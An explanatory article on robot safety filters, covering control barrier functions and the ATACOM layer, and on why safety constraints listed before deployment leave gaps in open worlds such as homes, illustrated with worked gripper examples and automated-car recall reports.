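# Specifying robot safety constraints in advance for open-world tasks, and what happens when the set is incomplete

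## What a robot safety constraint is and what a guarantee covers

A robot safety constraint is a condition that a robot's controller must keep true while the robot works. For example, the gripper must stay at least five centimetres from a box, or a full cup must never pass over a laptop. Engineers write these conditions as inequalities, and control theory provides methods that provably keep a robot from violating them. Such proofs suit places where a designer can list the hazards beforehand, such as a fenced factory cell. Homes, streets and hospitals are what roboticists call open worlds, where nobody can list every object, person and situation a robot will meet. A safety proof remains correct there, but it covers only the listed constraints, so the robot can still break a glass that nobody listed.

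### From the camera to the motors

Suppose a robot arm is instructed to put a bowl on top of a cabinet. A policy, the program that picks the robot's next motion, receives camera images and the instruction. In many recent systems the policy is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a neural network trained to turn images and a written instruction into robot motions. The policy outputs a nominal command, such as a velocity for the gripper. A safety filter between the policy and the motors changes this command only as much as needed to satisfy every constraint. The motors then move the arm, the cameras and joint sensors take new measurements, and the cycle repeats.

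The parts of this cycle run at very different speeds. In *VLSA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted a robot arm with a filter called AEGIS. On the physical arm, the VLA model ran 15 times a second and the low-level controller ran 1,000 times a second. The surroundings can change in the meantime, so a sensible target can be out of date before the arm acts on it, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of learned robotics.

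The filter needs the robot's state and the constraints in numerical form. The state is the set of quantities that describe the robot at one moment, such as joint angles for an arm or position and heading for a wheeled robot, plus velocities where momentum matters. The constraints are inequalities that represent the scene. A designer can type them in, or a detection program can generate them from camera images. The filter does not adjust the motor commands for anything in the scene that the inequalities leave out.

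Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, divide a safety filter into a monitor, which tests whether the nominal command preserves safety, a fallback policy, which can keep the robot safe on its own, and an intervention scheme, which overrides the command when the test fails. Some filters leave the command alone until the robot reaches the edge of safety and then switch to the fallback policy, which can make the motion erratic. AEGIS belongs to a smoother family, the filters based on control barrier functions, which look for the nearest acceptable command in every cycle. (Other designs, the ATACOM layer among them, build the constraints into the controller itself.)

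### The safe set and the barrier condition

The constraint set is the set of safety conditions that the controller enforces at a given moment. The safe set is the set of robot states that satisfy all of them. Wang and colleagues instead use "constraint set" for the region of states in which the designer wants the robot to stay.

A control barrier function (CBF) expresses a constraint as a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For obstacle avoidance, $h$ is usually the distance to the obstacle minus a margin.

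A designer wants the safe set to be forward invariant, meaning that a robot that starts in the set stays in it at all later times. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), the standard introduction to the subject, defines safety as forward invariance. It calls a system safe "with respect to the set", which ties safety to the particular set the designer has chosen.

A robot's state changes continuously, so it can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary, where $h = 0$. In the 1940s the mathematician Nagumo proved that a set is invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing anywhere on that boundary. His condition doesn't specify what the robot should do in the interior. Some earlier methods required that $h$ never decrease anywhere, which would prevent a gripper from approaching a box at all. The modern CBF condition allows $h$ to decrease, but more and more slowly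 as it nears zero.

Ames and colleagues state the condition for robots whose motion has the control-affine form

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u .$$

Here $\dot{x}$ is the rate of change of the state and $u$ is the command. The term $f(x)$ describes how the state would drift with the command at zero, as a heavy arm sags or a rolling cart rolls on, and $g(x)$ describes how strongly the command acts in each direction. The function $h$ is a control barrier function if, at every state,

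$$\sup_{u \in U}\big[\,\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x) + \nabla h(x)\cdot g(x)\,u\,\big] \;\ge\; -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

The gradient $\nabla h$ gives the direction in which $h$ grows fastest, so the bracket is $\dot{h}$, the rate at which $h$ changes under the command $u$. $U$ is the set of commands the motors can carry out, and the supremum means that at least one of them must satisfy the inequality. The function $\alpha$ on the right is strictly increasing, with $\alpha(0)=0$. In the simplest version $\alpha(h)=\gamma h$, where the gain $\gamma$ is positive and has units of 1/s. A larger $h$ therefore allows a faster approach to the boundary. At $h=0$ the right-hand side is zero, and the inequality reduces to Nagumo's condition.

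The condition says that a good command exists. To find the one closest to what the policy proposed, the filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u \in U}\ \|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)) .$$

The expression $\|u-u_{\text{nom}}\|^2$ measures how far the filter's command $u$ departs from the nominal command $u_{\text{nom}}$. Minimising it subject to the constraint is a quadratic program, because the expression is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$, and a computer can solve it in real time. If the nominal command already satisfies the constraint, it passes through unchanged. Each additional constraint adds its own inequality to the program. Ames and colleagues prove that any controller obeying the inequality keeps the safe set forward invariant, provided that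 the command does not jump as the state changes and the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the set's boundary.

### A box on the list and a glass that is not

One dimension is enough to see what this theorem covers. A gripper moves along a straight line towards a box 0.25 m away, and the motors set its speed directly, so $f=0$ and $g=1$. The designer has listed the box with a margin of 0.05 m. That gives $h = 0.25 - 0.05 = 0.20$ m at the start, and $h$ shrinks by exactly the distance the gripper travels, so $\dot h = -u$. With a gain of 2 per second the condition becomes $-u \ge -2h$, or

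$$u \le 2h = 0.4\ \text{m/s}.$$

The policy outputs 0.6 m/s and the filter cuts it to 0.4 m/s. As the gripper advances, the limit falls with $h$. If the policy keeps outputting 0.6 m/s, the gripper moves at the limit and $h$ follows the curve $0.20\,e^{-2t}$. Because $h$ approaches zero without reaching it, the gripper keeps slowing as it nears a point five centimetres from the box.

If a glass stands 0.10 m ahead of the gripper, between it and the box, but the constraint set stays the same, the quadratic program doesn't change. The gripper reaches the glass when $0.20\,e^{-2t} = 0.10$, after about 0.35 seconds, and hits it at 0.2 m/s, breaking it. At that moment $h$ is still 0.10 m, so the robot is well inside its safe set, and the filter has enforced the box constraint correctly.

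If the designer had added one inequality for the glass, with the same margin, the glass's function would have started at 0.05 m and capped the speed at 0.1 m/s, and the gripper would have stopped before reaching it.

A lower gain would make the filter more cautious. Hu and colleagues use a gain of 10 in their simulations, while *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.25 for mobile robots. With a gain of 10, the filter would not change the 0.6 m/s command until $h$ fell to 0.06 m, so the gripper would hit the glass at full speed. With a gain of 0.25, the gripper would reach the glass after almost three seconds, moving at 0.025 m/s by then, and the glass might survive. Caution about a listed object can therefore soften a collision with an unlisted one, but this depends on where the unlisted object is. If the glass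 were to the side, on a path leading away from the box, the lower gain would not soften the collision.

The collision does not refute the theorem, because the theorem concerns the set defined by $h$, and $h$ measures the distance to the box. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is a proven property of a model, from an operational guarantee, which is a claim about the real machine in its real surroundings. The first yields the second only where the assumptions hold. In the example, the false assumption is that the box is the only thing in the gripper's way, and it appears nowhere in the mathematics above. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. Safety was the most common guarantee, but the papers often left their assumptions about sensing and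 perception underspecified. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) acknowledges that its proofs are only as good in a deployed car as the models and assumptions behind them.

Hu and colleagues plot $h$ over time as the arm nears an obstacle and take its staying positive as confirmation that the filter works. The plot does confirm that the filter enforces the constraint it was given, but $h$ would also stay positive in the run with the glass, up to the moment of impact. A count of actual collisions, which Hu and colleagues also report, is therefore more informative.

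### Four ways a constraint set falls short

The glass is an unmodelled object, meaning that it is physically present but no constraint represents it. The filter behaves the same way whether the designer never thought of glasses or the detector missed this one.

A rule is missing when the constraint set represents the objects involved but lacks a requirement about them. A robot may have coordinates for both the laptop and the cup of water in its gripper, and keep the cup from touching the laptop, yet have no rule against carrying the water over the keyboard. Ravichandran and colleagues tested simulated robots in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area. They set some goals so that the ordinary controller would steer the robot somewhere it should not go, for example through the gaps in a line of traffic cones closing off an area. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of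 the 30 violations in simulation and none of 15 on a real four-legged robot. In both sets of trials, the researchers attributed no failures to enforcement. The design made this result almost certain, since a filter does not intervene to enforce a rule it lacks, and the trials do not measure how often missing rules matter in ordinary use. They do show that a filter can enforce its rules flawlessly and fail completely to prevent harm in the same run.

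An existing constraint can also be wrong. It is stale if it was correct when the designer or detector made it but the scene has since changed. Suppose someone pushes the box 0.10 m towards the gripper after the system has recorded its position. The filter still uses the old position, so the gripper hits the box at 0.1 m/s while $h$ is 0.05 m. Other constraints are inaccurate from the start. Hu and colleagues report collisions in which their processing of depth data made the obstacle appear smaller than it was, so the arm kept the required distance only from that smaller shape.

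Finally, a constraint may guard only part of the robot. The AEGIS theorem covers only the end-effector, the hand at the end of the arm, which Hu and colleagues enclose in an ellipsoid. The elbow and other links have no constraint, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these links occasionally collide. The ellipsoid has a fixed size, so a long spoon in the gripper would stick out of it and be unprotected too. Readers could easily mistake this guarantee for one that covers the whole robot.

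These defects need different fixes. A better detector may find the glass, but it will not supply the rule about water and laptops. Neither the detector nor the rule protects the elbow.

### Premises that every such guarantee needs

Even with a complete constraint set, the proof would still assume known dynamics, an exact state estimate, a safe start and a solvable optimization problem. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) uses the term "operational design domain" for the assumptions under which a filter's monitor is valid, including the dynamics, the permitted disturbances and the perception software. Engineers can test these assumptions on the robot they have, but they cannot test for objects nobody has anticipated.

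Known dynamics means that $f$ and $g$ describe the real machine. If an unmodelled force pushes the gripper towards the box at a steady 0.1 m/s, the filter balances the push only at $h=-0.05$ m, where it commands a retreat at the same speed and the whole margin is gone. More generally, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a relaxed version of the safe set stays invariant under disturbances. A designer who knows the maximum disturbance can widen the margin to match.

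The same premise includes the continuous-time model, but a computer issues a command and holds it until the next update. Wang and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider safety between updates too. In the example, updating every 0.05 seconds does no harm. If the computer held the first command of 0.4 m/s for a full second, the gripper would hit the box, which is only 0.25 m away.

The proof also assumes that the state is known exactly. If the gripper is 0.06 m further forward than its sensors indicate, a margin of 0.05 m does not prevent contact. Robust versions of the method tighten the constraint to cover the worst state consistent with the measurements, and *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes an extension to learned perception that preserves safety as long as perception errors stay within a bound. This helps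 when a box's measured position is slightly wrong, but not when the detector misses a glass entirely, because then there is no measurement whose error can be bounded. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore treat failed detections as a separate source of uncertainty.

Forward invariance means that the robot stays in the safe set if it starts there. For a fixed list of constraints, an engineer can check this starting condition once, before switching the robot on. When a detector adds constraints during operation, the condition must be checked again after every addition. If the detector first reports a glass when the gripper is 0.03 m away, and the required margin is 0.05 m, the gripper is immediately outside the safe set. The filter will then command it to back away, as Ames and colleagues' theorem provides for states outside the set, but the guarantee that it would never enter the margin has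 already failed. Ravichandran and colleagues explicitly assume that no update will suddenly classify the robot's current position as unsafe. In practice, this requires the perception system to recognise a hazard before the robot enters the unsafe area.

The quadratic program must also have a solution. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that it may have none when safety constraints conflict with the limits of the motors. Ravichandran and colleagues argue that theirs always has one, because a zero command is permitted. That is right for a robot that can stop instantly, is inside its safe set and faces stationary obstacles. A heavy arm moving at 0.6 m/s with a maximum deceleration of 1 m/s² needs 0.18 m to stop. If a box is 0.10 m ahead, the arm satisfies the distance constraint now but will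 violate it whatever the filter commands. The designer therefore has to build the braking distance into $h$, and the safe set shrinks as speed rises, as Wang and colleagues show for a car on a race track. Position constraints on robots that accelerate also need an extended form of the barrier condition, because the command affects the distance only through its second derivative. When the program has no solution, the robot's behaviour depends on whatever fallback the designer has provided.

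## Listing hazards before deployment and why the list stays incomplete

The constraints in a safety filter usually come from a hazard analysis, in which the manufacturer works out how a machine could hurt someone and what to do about it. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets out the steps in an annex. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive.

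The manufacturer first sets the limits of the machine, meaning its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Union defines such misuse as use outside the instructions that "may result from readily predictable human behaviour". The manufacturer then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from the severity and probability of injury, and decides which risks are too high. It must remove those risks through design where possible. It adds protective measures against the rest and warns users about any risk that remains.

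A robot arm that carries drinks in a kitchen is intended to move cups from the worktop to the table. Foreseeable misuse includes an owner handing it a pan of hot oil, or a child hanging from its forearm. One hazard is a scald, which is severe for a toddler and likely enough if the robot carries coffee every day. The designer might first require cups with lids. If that is impractical, the designer can add a constraint that keeps a full cup upright and half a metre from people, and then put a warning in the manual. The safety filter that enforces this constraint is therefore a protective measure, and it is given constraints only for hazards that somebody has already identified. Designers repeat the process, so a later round can catch a hazard that the first one missed, but only if someone notices it.

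The annex also narrows the list by defining a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health. Water on a laptop doesn't qualify unless somebody could get a shock, although the regulation's stated aim includes protecting domestic animals and property "where appropriate". ISO 13482, the international standard for personal-care robots, suits homes better. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) says the standard's 2014 edition covers hazards to people and, where relevant, to domestic animals and property. The standard too assumes intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Some home robots may fall outside the Machinery Regulation, because it excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules on low-voltage or radio equipment.

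The regulation is stricter for robots that learn after sale. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment and prevent the machine from changing its own settings or rules, even while learning, in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation. If a robot writes new safety rules in a customer's kitchen, the company would presumably have to show in advance that those rules cannot create a danger, even though nobody has read them yet.

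The law on such robots changed again in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where that law's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that manufacturers will then, in principle, not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

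### Closing the world

Factories deal with unlisted objects mostly by keeping them out. The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the cell around it, and both received new editions in 2025. In a traditional cell, a fence surrounds the arm, a switch on the gate stops it when someone enters, and fixtures hold each part in a known position. The designer doesn't have to predict what a visitor might carry or wear, because the visitor stays outside. The fence also protects people the robot's sensors don't detect. This leaves a short list of the arm, the parts, the gate, and the technician who goes in for maintenance. Where people work beside the arm, designers rely on monitored distances or limits on contact force, and they have to list more hazards.

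Similarly, the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to keep machines with self-evolving behaviour within a "defined task and movement space".

Developers of automated cars cannot fence off a city, so they define an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. They then have to list hazards only for that domain, and they can shrink it when they find a hazard the car cannot handle. The robotaxi company Waymo shrank its domain in 2026. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they had detected on faster roads. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), noted in its reply that Waymo had tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it developed a permanent fix.

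Restricting the domain helps only if the company or the car can tell when conditions fall outside it. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six occasions in April 2026 when its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. In Ravichandran and colleagues' trials, an obstacle-only filter had also let robots through gaps between cones.

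Waymo gave two possible explanations for the May events, which may both be true. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or they may have prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. If the second explanation is right, the constraint was on the list but ranked below another, so designers have to get the order of constraints right as well as their content. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The new version ranks construction zones more appropriately against other hazards and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

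Neither approach works well in a home. A fence would keep out the people the robot is there to help. An ODD would have to describe every kitchen in which a buyer might use the robot, and most households have no operations team to withdraw the robot when the home changes, for example when the family gets a cat.

### Thirty objects and 4,350 candidate rules

Suppose a designer tries to write the rules for one kitchen anyway. The kitchen holds 30 objects, and the designer considers five relations between them: above, beside, inside, touching and leaning against. Order matters, because a cup of water above a laptop is a hazard and a laptop above a cup of water usually isn't. The number of candidate rules is

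$$30 \times 29 \times 5 = 4{,}350 .$$

One person could review all 4,350 candidate rules in 72.5 hours, or about nine working days, at one minute per rule, and most of the answers are obvious. A thirty-first object adds 300 candidates, or another five hours. The number of candidates therefore makes listing tedious but doesn't by itself make it hopeless.

Context makes listing hazards much harder. An empty cup and a cup of water need different motions near electronics, as Tsai and colleagues point out, and metal and plastic carry different risks near a microwave. If every object has two states that matter, each pair has four combinations of states and the total rises to 17,400 decisions, or about seven weeks of work at one minute each. Rules about three objects at a time start from 30 × 29 × 28 = 24,360 ordered triples, before counting the possible relations among them. If a hazard depends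 on a relation that is not among the table's five, the designer will not find it by reviewing the table for longer.

A camera also can't detect some of the relevant states. A dangerously hot glass can look almost identical to a cold one. In another of Tsai and colleagues' examples, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is still rinsing the cloth when another task interrupts it. Later someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The designer may have listed a rule against using a dirty cloth, but the robot can't tell whether paint remains from the look of the folded cloth or from a task record marked "cleaned".

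A designer could instead forbid everything that nobody has approved. The robot would then refuse a good deal of harmless work, such as putting a cup on a new tray before someone has added the tray to the list. It could also still do something dangerous, because people approve descriptions, such as "lift the lamp off the table", and the same description can cover both safe and dangerous situations.

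John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, called the general form of this difficulty the qualification problem. His 1980 paper on circumscription uses the example of crossing a river by boat. If it is a rowing boat, the oars and rowlocks must be present, intact and compatible with each other. A programmer can keep adding conditions until the rule is nearly unusable, and a reader will still be able to think of another.

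McCarthy asked when a program may conclude that a plan will work. A safety designer who asks when a motion will do no harm faces a similarly open-ended list of conditions. Carrying a cup to the table is safe if the cup isn't cracked, the table is level, no hand is in the way, the tablecloth won't slide, and so on. McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, lets a program assume that the only things preventing a boat from working are those that follow from the facts it has. If a leak is later added to those facts, the program can withdraw its conclusion that the boat will work. A safety filter similarly assumes that nothing outside its constraint set is hazardous, but it can't revise that assumption, so another part of the robot has to detect the new fact and add a constraint.

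### The lamp, the cord and the pitcher

Tsai and colleagues describe a hazard that could be missing from even a very long list. A household robot has to move a desk lamp. It may have handled lamps and glassware before, but this time the cord is looped around a glass pitcher's handle, and the pitcher stands close to the table's edge. The arm follows a path that avoids every collision, but the cord tightens and drags the pitcher off the table.

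The robot can obey a rule to keep its arm clear of the pitcher throughout and still cause the accident. A complete table of 4,350 rules for the kitchen might not prevent it either, because the rules cover only pairs of objects and this hazard involves three. The table's five relations also do not include "looped around".

Adding the cord to the list of objects would not be enough, because the robot must also represent how the cord connects the lamp to the pitcher. If it doesn't, the failure is in grounding, the step that turns a requirement in words into something the controller can check. If it does and pulls anyway, Tsai and colleagues place the fault later, in predicting the effect of the motion, forming a constraint from it or enforcing that constraint. If the robot cannot see whether the cord passes through the handle, they would have it look from another viewpoint or ask the user before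 moving the lamp.

The paper also proposes a test for the problem. An experimenter keeps the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher fixed, and changes only whether moving the lamp can pull the pitcher. A robot that behaves identically in both cases has not accounted for the cord. The example is a thought experiment, and the paper reports no trials, so it does not show how often the problem would occur in real homes.

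### What road accidents and recalls show

Accident and defect records are better for automated cars than for household robots, because US authorities investigate serious crashes and require manufacturers to report safety defects. The best-documented death is Elaine Herzberg's, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing, when a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving software hit her.

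The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported in 2019 that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going, so it failed to recognise in time that she was crossing the car's path. The NTSB also found that the design did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

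Uber's software had a class for pedestrians, but it didn't expect one to cross there, and its predictions depended on an object's class staying the same. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors, which puts part of the fault in the hazard analysis. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. It also removed a one-second delay in emergency braking that had been meant to reduce false alarms.

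The software in Waymo's 2024 recall had a different fault. On 21 May 2024 a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. Nobody was hurt. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company explained that four conditions had to hold together for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
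- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- No other object stood nearby that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. If so, the software detected something where the pole stood but scored it too low. The other conditions help explain how the error could go unnoticed. If there had been a mapped road edge or a parked car beside the pole, the Waymo vehicle would have avoided the pole anyway, and a test there would have gone well despite the low score.

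Waymo had updated both the software and the maps on all 672 affected vehicles by 6 June. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), an analysis on a blog about autonomous-vehicle safety, argues that there was no mapping error. But Waymo said its map updates ensured that the map met the company's own specifications near poles, which implies that it had fallen short in some places. Both accounts could be right about different things. An alley may have no kerb between a pole and the driveable surface, so a map without an edge there can be accurate. Adding an edge anyway puts a virtual barrier between the vehicle and the pole.

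A year later Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers seven collisions that NHTSA had raised with the company and nine more that Waymo disclosed, all between December 2022 and December 2024. None of them caused an injury.

The missing element is harder to identify here because Waymo attributed the collisions to how the software detected the object "or" how it responded, and entered "not reported" for the cause. A car that never detects a chain needs better perception, while one that detects the chain but treats it as something it can drive through needs a different rule or penalty. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports that NHTSA had described several of the collisions under investigation as involving "clearly visible objects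 that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". This doesn't establish whether detection or response failed, since a chain that a driver sees easily may still be hard for a laser scanner to detect.

Waymo released the corrected software on 7 November 2024 and had installed it across the fleet by 26 December, just over two years after the first collision. The company had already identified gates and similar barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024. It claims that the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of these collisions, but not that it eliminated them.

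Sometimes a list includes the right rule, but the rule stops applying too soon. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. A designer also has to specify what evidence allows the car to drive on, and the paint-covered cloth raises the same problem in a home.

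These failures involved pedestrians, poles, gates and school buses, which a designer would think of early in any hazard analysis for a car. In the Uber and utility-pole cases, the software made errors in predicting what an object would do or in scoring the harm of hitting it. A checklist of objects would have looked complete in both cases. Recalls also reveal only hazards that have already been discovered, and estimating how many remain is a separate statistical problem.

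### When a short list is enough

A short, fixed list of hazards can still be enough if the designer controls what enters the robot's workspace, as in a fenced factory cell. Some household machines could also meet this condition. For example, an arm inside a closed cabinet could move plates from a rack into a dishwasher, with a switch that stops the arm whenever someone opens the door. The designer would know the rack, the dishwasher and the reach of every link. The arm might break a forgotten wine glass, but the door would keep the pieces away from people, and an owner might accept that loss.

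Making a robot slow and light shortens the list of hazards. A small floor robot that moves gently doesn't need a separate constraint for every chair leg, because bumping into one does no damage. Its designer still has to account for stairs, and for cords, because even a light robot may pull down a lamp if it snags the cord.

The hazard list is adequate only while the conditions it assumes hold. If the owner takes the dishwasher arm out of its cabinet and bolts it to the worktop, the arm can reach kettles, knives and children, none of which appear in the original analysis. The European Union classes such a change as a "substantial modification" if it creates a new hazard that the manufacturer did not foresee and the machine needs new guards as a result.

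## Building the known constraints into the controller

A designer who knows the hazards in advance, as with the dishwasher arm in its closed cabinet, still has to make the robot avoid them. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, did this for two robot foundation models, which are large policies pretrained on recordings of many robots and tasks. Developers usually train such models to imitate demonstrations, and expect safe demonstrations to produce safe behaviour. Tölle and colleagues argue that imitation does not guarantee safety. Some of the recordings it would need are also too dangerous to make, such as one of a person stepping within reach of a heavy arm. They passed the policy's output through a layer called ATACOM before it reached the motors, and did no safety training.

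### How the layer reshapes a command

ATACOM is short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold". Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, write each constraint as a function $k$ of the state that must not become positive, so $k$ is the negative of a barrier function $h$. They then add a slack variable $\mu$, which measures how much room the robot has left, and turn the inequality into an equation:

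$$k(x) + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0 .$$

The constraint manifold is the set of all pairs $(x, \mu)$ that satisfy this equation. For the gripper that starts 0.20 m from the edge of the box's margin, the equation is $x - 0.20 + \mu = 0$, where $x is the distance travelled, and the manifold is a straight line on a graph of slack against position. For an arm with seven joints, it is a curved surface in many dimensions. The tangent space at a point of the manifold contains the directions that run along the surface there. A robot that always moves in one of these directions stays on the manifold, and so stays in the safe set as long as the slack never becomes negative.

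To keep the slack from becoming negative, Liu and colleagues let it change only at the rate

$$\dot\mu = \alpha(\mu)\,u_\mu ,$$

where $u_\mu$ is a virtual command that the layer computes alongside the motor command. The function $\alpha$ is zero when the slack is zero and grows with it. The less slack remains, the more slowly it can shrink, and it never runs out in finite time.

For the gripper, staying on the manifold means $u + \alpha(\mu)u_\mu = 0$. The layer takes the direction of unit length that satisfies this equation and moves along it by the amount of the nominal command, which gives

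$$u = \frac{\alpha(\mu)}{\sqrt{1+\alpha(\mu)^2}}\;u_{\text{nom}} .$$

Tölle and colleagues used $\alpha(\mu) = e^{10\mu} - 1$ on their Franka arm. The factor in front of $u_{\text{nom}}$ starts at 0.99, so a nominal command of 0.6 m/s hardly changes. The factor falls to 0.54 when 5 cm of slack remain and to 0.10 when 1 cm remains, at which point the gripper moves at about 0.06 m/s.

The unlisted glass still breaks. When the gripper reaches it, 0.10 m from the start, the slack for the box is 0.10 m and the gripper is moving at 0.52 m/s.

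The factor also applies to commands to back away, so a gripper 1 cm from the limit retreats at a tenth of the speed the policy commanded. A filter based on control barrier functions would leave the retreat unchanged, but it must solve an optimisation problem in every cycle, while ATACOM needs only matrix operations. In two or three dimensions, ATACOM does not change motion parallel to the face of the box.

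The full command has three terms:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = u_{\text{drift}}(x) + u_{\text{err}}(x) + B(x)\,u_{\text{nom}} .$$

The matrix $B$, whose columns are directions in the tangent space, reshapes the command. The drift term compensates for changes that would happen even with a zero command, as when a cart keeps rolling or an obstacle approaches. In Tölle and colleagues' settings, this term acts only when the drift pushes the robot towards a limit. The error term is zero inside the safe set. If a knock pushes the arm past a limit, the error term drives it back, faster the further it has gone.

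### What the guarantee requires

Liu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there, and that one that starts slightly outside returns to it. Like the barrier-function theorem, the proof assumes that the dynamics are known and that some command within the motors' limits satisfies every constraint. It also requires that the number of constraints at their limits at once not exceed the number of independent commands. A seven-joint arm can therefore be at no more than seven limits at once, and no two of those limits may constrain the same direction of motion.

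Disturbances weaken the guarantee. As with a barrier-function filter, a push of bounded size can carry the robot past a limit, but only by a bounded distance.

When no command satisfies all the constraints, ATACOM returns a least-squares compromise between them. This keeps the program running, but the command may cause a collision. Liu and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation with ten obstacles that moved as fast as the robot. Even when ATACOM had the obstacles' exact velocities, the robot reached its target without a collision in only 90% of 1,000 episodes. When ATACOM treated the obstacles as stationary at each step, the robot did so in 34%.

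The proof also treats time as continuous, so the layer has to run faster than the policy. On the Franka arm, the policy issued commands at 15 Hz and ATACOM ran at 60 Hz, so the layer recalculated all three terms four times for each new command. A gripper moving at 0.6 m/s travels 4 cm between the policy's updates and 1 cm between the layer's. The policy is a large neural network and cannot easily run faster, but the layer can because it needs only the robot's state and the constraint formulas. In a simulated air hockey task with an accurate model of the robot, Liu and colleagues still found violations in 0.1% of episodes, which they attributed mainly to the 50 Hz update rate and imperfect tracking by the joint controller. Violations became more common when they set the arm's speed limit in the layer higher than its real limit, because the motors then could not fully carry out the commands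 meant to keep the arm safe.

### The constraints on the arm

Tölle and colleagues gave the Franka arm three kinds of constraint. The simplest keeps each joint angle $q$ between its mechanical limits:

$$\frac{(q-\bar q)^2}{\Delta q^2} - 1 \le 0 .$$

Here $\bar q$ is the middle of the joint's range and $\Delta q$ is half its width. For a joint that can turn from −2 to 2 radians, the expression equals −0.19 at 1.8 radians and zero at either end.

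For the other two, they covered the critical parts of the arm with spheres, since the distance from a sphere to a flat surface is easy to compute. A sphere with its centre at $p$ and radius $r$ stays inside the workspace if, along each axis,

$$p_{\min} - p + r \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p - p_{\max} + r \le 0 .$$

If the tabletop is the lowest permitted height, the centre of a sphere with a 5 cm radius must stay at least 5 cm above it. The spheres protect more of the robot than the single ellipsoid AEGIS puts around the gripper, but none of these formulas includes an object the gripper is holding. Tölle and colleagues say that spheres can also stop the arm from hitting itself, but they do not list a self-collision constraint for either experiment.

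The third constraint keeps each sphere away from a box drawn around an obstacle. It measures positions from the centre of the box, along its edges, and is printed as

$$-\lVert y - b\rVert \le 0, \qquad y = \Big(1-\frac{r}{\lVert p\rVert}\Big)\,p .$$

The point $y$ is where the line from the sphere's centre to the box's centre crosses the sphere's surface. The point $b$ is the point in the box nearest to $y$, which the program finds by clamping each coordinate of $y$ to the box's range along that axis.

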